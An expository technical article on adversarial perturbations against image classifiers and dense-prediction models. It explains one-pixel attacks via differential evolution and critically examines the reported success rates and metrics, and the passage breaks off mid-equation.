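# One-pixel attacks and adversarial attacks on semantic segmentation and object detection

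## Images, outputs and perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, chosen to make the model's output wrong. In computer vision, the input is an image, and the change may be too faint for a person to notice, or plainly visible but confined to a few pixels or even one. The attacked model may be a classifier, which gives one label to the whole image, or it may perform dense prediction, which produces many outputs per image. Two such tasks are semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and object detection, which finds and names each object.

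Evading a learned classifier is older than deep learning. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace it back to spammers who added characters to their emails to get past filters. Work on deep networks starts with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* coined the term "adversarial examples" for images that a network misclassifies after a hardly perceptible change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast way to make them. In March 2017, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, and Xie, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, extended the attacks beyond whole-image classification. In October 2017, Su, Vargas and Sakurai reported in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling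 Deep Neural Networks* that changing one pixel is sometimes enough to fool a classifier.

### Pixels, scores and margins

A colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers for the strengths of red, green and blue. Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, write an image as an array of size h × w × d, where h and w are the height and width in pixels and d is the number of colour channels. Image files usually store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers commonly rescale the values to between 0 and 1. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 pictures in ten classes, are 32 × 32 pixels, so each has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 colour values.

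A classifier turns these values into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z₁, …, z_m into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class y minus the highest score of any other class, z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j. An attack succeeds exactly when the margin drops below zero, the definition used in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a paper on few-pixel attacks.

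Most attacks also need a smooth quantity to optimize, usually the cross-entropy loss, −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives the correct class. The attacker tries to raise this loss, which training lowers. Loss and margin are related, but a higher loss does not always mean a smaller margin. Suppose a picture of a cat has logits 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for ship. The margin is 1, the probability of "cat" is about 0.71 and the loss is 0.35. One perturbation moves the logits to 2.4, 2.6 and 0. The margin is now −0.2, so the attack has worked, although the loss is only 0.84. Another perturbation leaves probabilities of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. Its loss is higher, at 1.02, but the model still labels the picture a cat. An attack that maximizes the loss can therefore keep raising it without changing the label, and this problem gets much worse when one image has half a million outputs.

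### One label per pixel

Semantic segmentation classifies every pixel in an image. Fischer and colleagues attacked a network on street scenes of 1024 × 512 pixels, which require 524,288 labels per image. Each pixel has its own logits, softmax probabilities and margin. The loss for the whole image is the average of the cross-entropy losses at the individual pixels, as in the attack by Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*. Xie and colleagues extend this view to detection, where the network classifies proposals, which are candidate boxes that might contain an object.

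With so many outputs, a single "right" or "wrong" no longer describes the result. The simplest score is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the correct label. The standard one is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, one takes the pixels where the prediction and the true labelling agree on that class, and divides their number by the number of pixels that carry the class in either of the two. *Recent progress in semantic image segmentation* (2018) gives the formula in terms of pixel counts. Written with sets, where T_c is the set of pixels that truly belong to class c, P_c is the set that the model labels as c, and C is the number of classes, it reads:

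$$\text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{|P_c \cap T_c|}{|P_c \cup T_c|}$$

The measured effect of an attack depends heavily on the choice of score. Suppose a scene has 900 pixels of road and 100 of pedestrian, and an attack turns every pedestrian pixel into road. Pixel accuracy is still 90%. The road class has an IoU of 900/1,000, or 0.9, and the pedestrian class has an IoU of 0, so mIoU falls to 45% because it weights every class equally, however few pixels the class covers. For comparison, the network of Long and colleagues reached an mIoU of 62.2% without any attack on the PASCAL VOC 2012 benchmark, the best result at the time.

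An output's receptive field is the part of the input image that can influence it, so the size of the field limits how far away a changed pixel can have an effect. In the three segmentation networks that Long and colleagues built, the receptive fields were 355, 404 and 907 pixels across. On an image of 500 × 500 pixels, a pixel at the centre lies inside the 404-pixel field of roughly 65% of all positions. One pixel can therefore in principle affect distant labels, though the effect may be small. Large receptive fields also restrict the attacker. Metzen and colleagues point out that the fields of different outputs largely overlap, so an attacker cannot choose a separate perturbation for each label. A change that helps to flip one label may also help to keep another correct.

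### What counts as a small change

Write x for the original image, x′ for the attacked one and δ = x′ − x for the perturbation. The literature measures the size of δ mostly in three ways, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set side by side:

- L0 is the number of entries that differ.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
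- L∞ is the largest change to any single colour value.

L0 is ambiguous because an "entry" can be a pixel or a colour value. Turning a black pixel white changes one pixel but three colour values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs. Su and colleagues write the image as a vector with one element per pixel, although their algorithm picks a red, a green and a blue value for the pixel it changes. Counting pixels makes sense for few-pixel attacks, so the pixel budget k is the largest number of pixels an attacker may change, regardless of how many colour channels change in each.

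Two perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image show how much the measures can differ. The first turns one black pixel white. The second shifts every colour value by 8/255, about 3% of the full range.

| Perturbation | Pixels changed (L0) | Colour values changed | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One black pixel turned white | 1 | 3 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 1 |
| Every value shifted by 8/255 | 1,024 | 3,072 | (8/255)·√3072 ≈ 1.74 | ≈ 0.031 |

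The two perturbations have practically the same Euclidean length, but the second changes about a thousand times as many pixels, and the first is 32 times larger in L∞. Whether a perturbation counts as small therefore depends on the measure. Even naming the measure may not be enough, because Szegedy and colleagues divide the sum of squares by the number of values before taking the root, which gives about 0.031 for both perturbations. None of the three measures tracks human vision closely. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such metric perfectly measures perceived similarity, and they use these because earlier work did.

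The first perturbation is sparse, meaning that it changes few pixels but may change each by any amount. The second is dense and may change every pixel, each by a small bounded amount. A model that resists one kind can still fail badly against the other.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attack uses the model's gradients, so the attacker needs the architecture and the weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, either the predicted label alone or the label and the probabilities. White-box access is the natural assumption when testing a defence, since an attacker who knows more should never do worse.

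A targeted attack aims at a chosen wrong output, such as "ship" for a picture of a cat. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output and is therefore easier. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report separate figures for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one drawn at random. With a thousand classes, an untargeted attack can succeed by causing a trivial error, such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) therefore uses targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

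Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that those made on one model also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues measured this with two small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network with wider layers misclassified 6.6% of the examples made for the other, which in turn misclassified 20.3% of those made for the wider network. These rates are modest, but random noise of greater average size caused no errors in either network, so the perturbations evidently exploit something that the two networks share. A black-box attacker, who lacks full access to the target model, can therefore train a substitute, make adversarial examples on it and try them on the target.

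### Following the gradient

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image lists, for every colour value, how fast the loss rises when that value rises a little. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step from it:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here J is the loss, θ is the model's weights and ε is the permitted L∞ size. Each value moves up or down by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, where people can still read the digits easily, one of the tested networks misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

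They explain this success with a linear model. If the model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the best perturbation that changes each input by at most ε shifts the output by εmn. A larger image has more inputs, so many invisible changes can add up to a large effect. Of the two perturbations in the table, changing 3,072 values by 8/255 can shift a linear score by about 96m, while changing three values of average weight by a full unit can shift it by at most 3m. At equal Euclidean length, the dense perturbation is about 32 times as effective. This account alone suggests that changing one pixel is a poor attack, unless that pixel has unusually large weights.

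Projected gradient descent repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the permitted distance of the original image and iterate

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

where α is a small step size and Π, the projection, pulls any value that has strayed too far back to the limit. A targeted version puts the desired wrong label in place of y and steps downhill. For five test images, Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points each, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better. That is an empirical claim about dense perturbations under an L∞ limit, and it doesn't carry over to sparse ones. A gradient describes the slope where the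 search currently stands, and a pixel that jumps from black to white travels the whole length of its range. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* derives a bound on the resulting error: it can be as large as the curvature of the margin along the way, and it does not shrink to nothing as it would for a tiny step.

### Defences that work and defences that only look as if they do

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs attacked during training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave half the weight in the loss to images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, and the error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues posed the general problem as a contest of two optimisations,

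$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} J(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

in which the inner maximum is the worst perturbation from an allowed set S and the outer minimum is ordinary training against it. They approximated the inner part with projected gradient descent. Their CIFAR-10 model of 2017 kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attacks. When Athalye and colleagues attacked this defence afresh the following year, they measured 47%, so the claim held. They also cautioned that training only on L∞ perturbations gives limited protection under other measures, which is a reason not to expect much from it against a few wildly altered pixels.

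Such figures are robust accuracies, the share of test inputs that a model still handles correctly after the strongest attack tried. A measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, since a better attack can only lower it, and the gap can be very large. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier copy, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote stronger attacks that succeeded on every image.

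Gradient masking often causes such reversals. It occurs when a model's gradients mislead an attacker even though adversarial inputs exist nearby. The defence may include a step with no usable derivative or add randomness, or the network may have learned a loss surface on which following the gradient does not lead to those inputs. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on masked gradients.

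Athalye and colleagues list several signs of gradient masking: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient descent finds none, an attack with no size limit still fails on some images, or a black-box attack beats a white-box one. The last is a sign because a white-box attacker who used the extra knowledge well would do at least as well as a black-box attacker. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports the same pattern in few-pixel attacks. On models trained against a gradient-based sparse attack, a random search that ignores gradients fooled the models on far more images than the gradient-based attack did.

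## The one-pixel attack and how often it succeeds

The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues uses the probabilities that the model returns, not its gradients. The attacker tries different pixel positions and colours, builds new guesses from old ones, and keeps whichever work better. On the standard CIFAR-10 test set, the attack succeeded on 22.60% to 35.20% of images, depending on the network. The paper's current abstract gives a success rate of 67.97% for CIFAR-10 test images, but that figure comes from an unusually noisy collection of images.

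### The search problem

Su and colleagues write the attack as an optimization problem with a constraint. Let x be the image, e the perturbation, and f_adv the probability that the model gives to a chosen wrong class. The attacker wants

$$\max_{e} \; f_{adv}(x + e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|e\|_0 \le d$$

where ‖e‖₀ counts the changed pixels and d, their symbol for the pixel budget, is 1. The constraint puts no limit on the colour of that pixel. For an untargeted attack, the attacker can instead minimize the probability of the correct class.

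The paper illustrates this with a three-pixel image. With one value per pixel, the image is a point in three-dimensional space. Changing one pixel moves the point along a line parallel to one of the axes, and changing two moves it within a plane. In a colour image each pixel has three values, so changing one pixel moves the point within a three-dimensional box instead of along a line. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 of these boxes, one for each pixel.

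Each of the image's 1,024 pixels can take any of 256³ colours, so there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ possible one-pixel changes. Trying them all on a single image would take more than six months at a thousand model evaluations per second.

### Differential evolution step by step

Differential evolution, which Storn and Price published in 1997, searches large spaces without a gradient. It maintains a population of candidate solutions and makes new ones from the differences between those it already has. In the one-pixel attack, a candidate is a list of five numbers, (x, y, R, G, B): the position of the pixel and its new red, green and blue values. In the February 2018 version of their paper, Su and colleagues describe a targeted attack on CIFAR-10 that runs as follows:

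1. Draw 400 candidates at random, with positions spread evenly over the image and colour values from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127.
2. Apply each candidate to its own copy of the original image and query the model. The candidate's fitness is the probability of the target class.
3. For each candidate, now called a parent, pick three members of the population at random and combine them into a child.
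4. Query the model with the child. The child replaces its parent only if it is fitter.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the probability of the target class exceeds 50%, or for at most 100 generations.

In standard differential evolution, the formula for the child is

$$c_i = x_{r1} + F\,(x_{r2} - x_{r3})$$

where r1, r2 and r3 are the three random picks and F, which scales the step, is 0.5. Suppose the picks are the candidates in the first three rows below.

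| | x | y | R | G | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_r1 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| x_r2 | 14 | 8 | 120 | 250 | 30 |
| x_r3 | 6 | 12 | 60 | 150 | 130 |
| x_r2 − x_r3 | 8 | −4 | 60 | 100 | −100 |
| Child | 14 | 18 | 230 | 90 | 40 |

The child is an orange-red pixel at position (14, 18). If the parent raised the probability of "dog" to 0.12 and the child raises it to 0.19, the child replaces the parent. If the child only reaches 0.10, the parent stays. Many versions of differential evolution mix some of the parent's values into the child before comparing the two, a step called crossover. The one-pixel attack omits this step, so a child may have no values in common with its parent.

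Taking differences makes the search's step size adjust automatically. While the candidates are scattered, their differences are large and the children land far away. Once many candidates have gathered around a promising pixel, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. Because each child is compared only with its own parent, a mediocre candidate in an unexplored region can survive for a long time, which helps keep the population diverse.

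Su and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign instead of a minus, which is almost certainly a misprint. With a plus, the child in the example would be (20, 30, 290, 240, 170), whose red value exceeds the maximum of 255. Adding would also double the average coordinates each round, so parents at an average position of 16.5 would produce children at 33 on average, just outside a 32-pixel image. In a five-pixel follow-up, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018) print the same plus sign but call the term a "difference" in the text.

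A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 127 puts about 32% of the starting colour values below 0 or above 255. Su and colleagues also give no rule for handling these values, so anyone who reimplements the attack has to choose one. Clipping to the nearest permitted value would give the starting population many fully dark and fully bright channels, which may well help an attack that depends on a single conspicuous pixel.

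A run can use up to 400 × 100 = 40,000 evaluations, not counting the starting population. Su and colleagues report that producing an adversarial image took an average of 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations on the three CIFAR-10 networks and 25,600 on an ImageNet network. An average of 16,000 is about a millionth of the number of possible one-pixel changes to a CIFAR-10 image. In successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks, each colour channel of the chosen pixel moved by 123 to 145 levels on average, around half the full range.

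### Results on CIFAR-10

Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks based on designs from 2013 and 2014: the All Convolutional Network, Network in Network and VGG16. For the main experiment, they used images from a version of CIFAR-10 hosted by Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. They ran nine targeted attacks on each image, one for each wrong class, and counted the image as a success if at least one attack made the network choose the intended class. They later repeated the experiment on the original CIFAR-10 test set, where they also ran a separate untargeted attack.

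| Success rate | All Convolutional Network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle images, one targeted run | 19.82% | 23.15% | 17.09% |
| Kaggle images, any of nine targeted runs | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle images, random search | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
| Original test set, one targeted run | 3.56% | 4.93% | 6.00% |
| Original test set, any of nine targeted runs | 22.67% | 32.00% | 30.33% |
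| Original test set, one untargeted run | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

The attack succeeds more often on some images than on others. If each of the nine runs on the All Convolutional Network had an independent 19.82% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded on about 86% of the Kaggle images. The observed figure was 68.71%, so the successes must be clustered on the same images. Su and colleagues show a picture of a dog that can be moved into any of the other nine classes by changing one suitable pixel. For some other images, all nine runs failed to produce any wrong class.

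Some pairs of classes are also much easier to confuse than others. The attack can easily change a network's label from cat to dog, but hardly ever from cat to automobile. If it can change the label of many images from one class to another, it can usually do the reverse too. On the original test set, however, it often changed the label from ship to airplane but seldom did the reverse. Such exceptions differed between networks on the Kaggle images, so Su and colleagues doubt that an attacker could exploit them.

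A larger pixel budget raised the success rates considerably. With three pixels on the All Convolutional Network, a single targeted run succeeded 40.57% of the time, about twice as often as with one pixel, and at least one of the nine runs succeeded on 86.53% of images. The five-pixel rates are 44.00% and 86.34%. It would be surprising if two more pixels didn't raise the second, untargeted rate. The likely reason is in the caption of the results table, which assigns the five-pixel figures to Network in Network, although the text of Su and colleagues describes both experiments as attacks on the All Convolutional Network. If the caption is right, the three-pixel and five-pixel results aren't comparable.

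### The random-search baseline

Random search, which recolours randomly chosen pixels, serves as a control for differential evolution. On the Kaggle images, it fooled the All Convolutional Network on 49.70% of images, compared with 68.71% for differential evolution. On VGG16, the rates were 15.57% for random search and 63.53% for differential evolution. Su and colleagues conclude that vulnerable pixels are quite common in the two networks where random search did well.

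Any estimate of how common successful one-pixel changes are depends on the number of random guesses, which the paper reports inconsistently. In one sentence, random search makes 100 attempts per image, but a few lines later, random search and differential evolution each get 80,000 evaluations. The second figure also conflicts with the rest of the paper, where a single run of differential evolution stops at 40,000 evaluations and nine runs could use up to 360,000.

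For random search to have an even chance of success on an image within 100 attempts, about 0.7% of all combinations of position and colour, or about 120 million, must change the label. With 80,000 attempts, roughly 150,000 combinations would be enough, or about one in 115,000. An ordinary faulty pixel could plausibly cause an error if the 100-attempt reading is right, but if random search had 80,000 attempts, somebody would have to look for a pixel that causes one. The 100-attempt reading also makes the comparison unfair to random search, because its competitor had many thousands of guesses.

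The VGG16 result is the best evidence that differential evolution improves on random search. Random search mostly missed VGG16's vulnerable combinations, which suggests they are rarer, but differential evolution did almost as well on VGG16 as on the other networks. Part of that advantage could still come from using more evaluations.

### What the 68% measures

The Kaggle collection is an odd choice for measuring robustness. The textbook chapter *Image Classification (CIFAR-10) on Kaggle*, from Dive into Deep Learning, explains that only 10,000 of the competition's 300,000 test images count towards the score. The organisers added the other 290,000 to deter participants from labelling the test images by hand. If Su and colleagues sampled evenly from the whole collection, only about 17 of every 500 images came from the scored 10,000.

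Su and colleagues say that the original test images contain "much less practical noise", and that the networks classify them more accurately and with more confidence. An attack is easier when the model is already unsure. For example, if a model gives a noisy image of a cat a probability of 0.45 for "cat" and 0.40 for "dog", a very small perturbation is enough to change the label.

They also counted success differently in the two experiments. On the original test set, they attacked only images that the network classified correctly. On the Kaggle images, they attacked every image and treated the network's own prediction as the true label. An image that the network had already misclassified could therefore count as a success, even if the changed pixel corrected the mistake. Such an image shouldn't count, because its margin was negative before the attack.

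This counting rule can explain only a small part of the drop between the experiments, to success rates of 23% to 35%. The networks had accuracies of 86.94%, 87.70% and 85.45%. If these held for the sampled images and every misclassified image counted as a success, the success rates among correctly classified images would still be at least 64%, 69% and 57%.

Deriving untargeted success from nine targeted runs doesn't seem to inflate the rate much, even though it gives the attacker nine chances per image. On the original test set, Su and colleagues found derived rates of 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%, close to the direct rates of 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%. An untargeted search evidently finds the nearest wrong class without trying all nine, so it needs far fewer evaluations.

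The images themselves are the most plausible explanation, but the experiments also differed in other ways. For the original test set, Su and colleagues reduced the population to 300 and the number of generations to 50, which caps a run at 15,000 evaluations. They did this because, they said, attacks on the Kaggle images always succeed in early iterations. Yet their evaluation counts for those images correspond to averages of 31, 40 and 50 generations, and the VGG16 average of 20,000 evaluations exceeds the new cap. Some of those evaluations may have raised the confidence after the label had changed, but the lower cap probably still prevented some attacks from succeeding. They also modified two of the networks slightly, removing a pooling layer from one and a normalization step from the other.

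The sample sizes raise another doubt about the Kaggle figures. In the February 2018 version, Su and colleagues report using 500 images for each network, so any share of those images must be a multiple of 0.2%, but 68.71%, 72.85% and 63.53% are not. Either the samples were a different size or the rates are not simple shares of images. The figures for the original test set are consistent with their sample sizes of 500 images for the direct untargeted attack and 300 for the targeted one.

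The original test set is therefore the better basis for a statement about CIFAR-10 classifiers. Attack success rates on it are a third to a half of the Kaggle rates for untargeted attacks, and a fifth to a third for a single targeted run. With 500 images, the 95% intervals for the direct untargeted attack are about 19 to 26% for the All Convolutional Network, 31 to 39% for Network in Network and 27 to 36% for VGG16. VGG16 was the hardest of the three networks to fool on the Kaggle images, but on the original test set it was easier to fool than the All Convolutional Network.

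Su and colleagues lowered the one-pixel success rates in their comparison with other attacks but did not update the caption. The 2018 version listed 72.85% and 63.53%, beside about 98% for an earlier greedy attack by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan that used about 30 pixels. The final version lists 35.20% and 31.40% for the one-pixel attack. The caption still includes the claim that one pixel is enough to create adversarial images from "most of the natural images", which only the Kaggle figures support.

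### ImageNet and the changing abstract

The ImageNet experiment used AlexNet, which classified only 57.26% of unmodified images correctly. Each image was 227 × 227 pixels, about 50 times the size of a CIFAR-10 image, so there were about 8.6 × 10¹¹ combinations of position and colour. Su and colleagues did not increase the number of evaluations to match this larger search space. They ran an untargeted attack that lowered the probability of the true class and stopped when it fell below 5%. In the final version of the paper, the attack succeeded on 16.04% of 150 images.

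A sample of 150 images is too small to estimate the success rate precisely. The closest possible count to the reported rate is 24 images, or 16.00%, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 23%. Still, changing one pixel among more than 50,000 can sometimes change the label. It's unclear whether large images are inherently harder to attack, because the search covered a much smaller fraction of the possible one-pixel changes than it did on CIFAR-10.

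The abstract has given different figures over time:

| Version of the abstract | CIFAR-10 images fooled | Average confidence | ImageNet images fooled | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 70.97% | 97.47% | none reported | none reported |
| February 2018 | 68.36% | 73.22% | 41.22% | 5.52% |
| Current | 67.97% | 74.03% | 16.04% | 22.91% |

The average confidence is the mean probability that the model assigns to the wrong class after a successful attack. Its fall from 97.47% to 73.22% is probably due more to the stopping rule than to the networks. In November 2017 the search continued until the target class reached 99%, for up to 75 generations, but in February 2018 it stopped at 50%. Stopping at a lower threshold reduces the recorded confidence, so the later figure is not evidence that the models had become harder to mislead.

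The February 2018 figures, 68.36% and 73.22%, are averages over the three networks in the results table. The current headline figures, 67.97% and 74.03%, don't match those averages, although the table still contains the same rates for each network. The 67.97% is only 0.4 percentage points below the average, much less than the gap between the Kaggle images and the original test set. The abstract gives no rate for the original test set and mentions only "the same vulnerability".

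The revision was large for ImageNet. The earlier figure of 41.22% came from 600 validation images and has a 95% interval of about 37 to 45%. This interval does not overlap with that of the later figure, so the random choice of images is unlikely to explain the difference. The final version uses the test set instead, and Su and colleagues warn that how images are resized or cropped can affect both AlexNet's accuracy and the success rate. They convert the files to a lossless format before resizing them, a step missing from the February 2018 description.

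The way they counted images may also have contributed to the change. In February 2018, Su and colleagues wrote that they chose the 600 images at random, but they didn't mention checking that AlexNet classified them correctly before the attack. That check greatly affects the result when the network is wrong on almost 43% of unmodified images. The paper doesn't explain the change, though, and a sentence about a confidence of 5.53% remains in the final text next to the new figure of 22.91%. The 16.04% figure is the one to use, with its wide interval.

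### Five fainter pixels

A single pixel that jumps by half the brightness range can be easy to spot. In their follow-up, Su and colleagues acknowledge this problem and spread the change over five pixels, with a penalty on its size. A candidate now consists of five positions with a colour for each, 25 numbers in all. The attack is untargeted, and lower fitness is better:

$$\text{fitness} = 0.25\,P_t + 0.75\,C, \qquad C = \frac{R + G + B}{256}$$

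P_t is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. C is the cost of the change, so R, G and B must stand for the average changes in the colour channels. C gets the larger weight because, in the reported trials, perturbations with a low P_t were much easier to find than those with a low C.

The penalty made the colour changes much smaller. With F = 0.1, the average change per colour channel was 20.44 levels for the All Convolutional Network, 14.76 for Network in Network and 22.98 for VGG16, compared with more than 100 in the one-pixel attack. The attack changed the label on 71.86%, 77.64% and 56.49% of images, respectively. On AlexNet, it changed the label on 31.87% of 250 ImageNet images, with an average change of only 2.36 levels. As in the Kaggle experiment, an attack succeeds if it changes the model's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was right.

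The abstract makes the attack look slightly better than it was. It reports the success rates for F = 0.5 (72.29%, 78.24% and 61.28%) alongside the smaller distortions for F = 0.1. The distortions at F = 0.5 were 24.64, 18.99 and 24.62 levels.

Su and colleagues also tested variants of differential evolution on the All Convolutional Network. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the success rate from 70.63% to 72.00% and the distortion from 20.32 to 25.71 levels. Crossover of positions, colours or both made almost no difference. They infer that a position and a colour only work as a pair, so inheriting one without the other helps little. That may be true, but their evidence is weak because the success rates of the nine crossover settings lie between 70.86% and 72.29%, and a rate measured on 500 images is uncertain by about four percentage points in either direction.

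The follow-up attack also needed more evaluations, with every variant using the full 40,000 on average. The attack stops early only if the fitness falls below 0.007. A change of 20 levels per channel adds about 0.18 through the cost term alone, so a typical successful attack could not have met that threshold.

### Trying every possible pixel

All these rates depend on how well the search worked. If successes are counted correctly, the success rate is a lower bound on the share of vulnerable images, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Only an exhaustive search gives the exact share.

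Such a search is feasible on MNIST, whose images have 28 × 28 pixels with one brightness value each. With 256 possible values per pixel, each image has about 200,000 possible single-pixel changes. Covering all 10,000 test images takes around two billion evaluations, less than an eighth of the number needed for a single CIFAR-10 image. *AESOP* (2023) reports the results of this search for three well-trained convolutional networks. One of them, with ten convolutional layers, misclassified 0.22% of the unmodified test images. At least one single-pixel change altered this network's output for 2.16% of the images.

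These figures are exact for that network and test set, with no error from random search or from sampling within the set. The comparison is again with the network's original output rather than the true label, but at an error rate of 0.22% this affects at most 22 images. Across the three networks, the one-pixel error rate was three to ten times the ordinary error rate, although no one-pixel change altered the ten-layer network's output for about 98% of the images. The two-thirds success rate in the Kaggle experiment therefore does not hold for image classifiers in general.

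In the exhaustive search, vulnerable pixels also tend to be neighbours, so testing one pixel in every 2 × 2 block saves 75% of the work and still finds 94.53% of the attacks. For a given pixel, the brightness values that change the label usually form a long unbroken range, so testing every fifth value still finds 99.02% of the attacks. Most of the vulnerable pixels are near the centre of the image. The outermost ring of pixels accounts for 1.77% of the attacks and the next ring for 2.13%, so skipping both still finds 96.10%.

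This pattern helps explain how differential evolution can succeed after examining a millionth of the possibilities. Such a small search would almost certainly miss a single working combination of pixel and colour. But if CIFAR-10 images resemble MNIST digits in this respect, a patch of neighbouring pixels and a broad range of colours will work, and a small change to a near miss will often succeed. Confirming this would require exhaustive results for colour images.

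### Newer networks

There are few one-pixel results for current networks. As of late 2026, there is no well-established success rate for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them through attention, or for large models trained on both images and text. Researchers still use differential evolution to find single vulnerable pixels, for instance in digital pathology images, or to map all the vulnerable regions of a picture.

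The older success rates can't replace the missing rates for newer models, which are far more accurate. The CIFAR-10 networks of Su and colleagues had accuracies of 85 to 88%, and AlexNet misclassified more than two in five images. Higher accuracy might leave larger margins for an attacker to overcome, but on MNIST, changing one pixel could still change the predicted class of some images for a network with 99.78% accuracy. A useful new measurement would attack only correctly classified images, report the number of evaluations, and include a random search with the same number of evaluations.

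## Why one pixel can change a classification

The linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues attributes adversarial examples to accumulation, in which small changes to thousands of colour values add up in the score. A one-pixel attack changes only three colour values, yet it fools a classifier on roughly a quarter to a third of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Su and colleagues conclude that accumulation "might not be necessary" to explain why images are so sensitive to small perturbations. Their argument is weaker than it looks, because a one-pixel change is small only in the number of pixels it alters, and it can change that pixel's colour by a large amount.

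### The argument against accumulation

Su and colleagues make the argument in two sentences. Spelled out, it runs:

1. On the linear account, networks are sensitive to small perturbations because many small changes to the input add up.
2. A one-pixel perturbation is small and does not consist of many changes.
3. One-pixel perturbations change the label of a considerable number of images.
4. So accumulation is not needed to explain sensitivity to small perturbations.

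The second premise doesn't hold in the linear account's sense of "small", which is that no colour value changes by more than a small ε. A one-pixel perturbation is small only in the number of pixels it changes. In successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks, each colour channel of the chosen pixel moved by about half its range on average, 15 to 18 times as far as in a dense perturbation of 8 levels. Goodfellow and colleagues also claim only that linear behaviour is sufficient for adversarial examples and is their primary cause, so a second cause of misclassification doesn't contradict their claim.

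If colour values had no limits, changing one of them would be enough to change the output of even a purely linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the inputs. Raising one input far enough gives the highest score to the class with the largest weight on it, and lowering it far enough gives the highest score to the class with the smallest weight. Unless all the weights on that input are equal, these are different classes, so at least one of the two changes replaces the original class. The success of one-pixel attacks is surprising only because real colour values are limited to the range 0 to 255.

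Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, removed that limit a year before the one-pixel attack appeared. They rescaled the images so that values lay on both sides of zero, then picked a pixel at random and replaced each of its colour values with p or −p, matching the original sign. They tried p = 1, 5, 10 and 100 on 1,000 random test images per dataset, counting only images that the network had classified correctly. The share of pixels that changed the label grew with p. At p = 100, far outside the range of real images, almost 80% of the randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pixels changed the label. This is close to the 90% expected from a linear classifier with ten classes and random weights, where an extreme change in a random direction favours one of the nine wrong classes nine times out of ten.

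### What a permitted change can do

Changing one pixel within the permitted range has little effect on a linear model. If every weight has size m, the change lowers the margin by at most 3m, compared with about 96m for a dense change of 8/255. The full 3m requires each of the pixel's channels to change by the full range. For a mid-grey pixel, the margin falls by at most 1.5m. The average changes that Su and colleagues measured would lower it by 1.4m to 1.7m, about a sixtieth of the dense effect.

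A real network is not linear, so its margin M after a colour change v at one pixel is

$$M(x + v) = M(x) + g \cdot v + r$$

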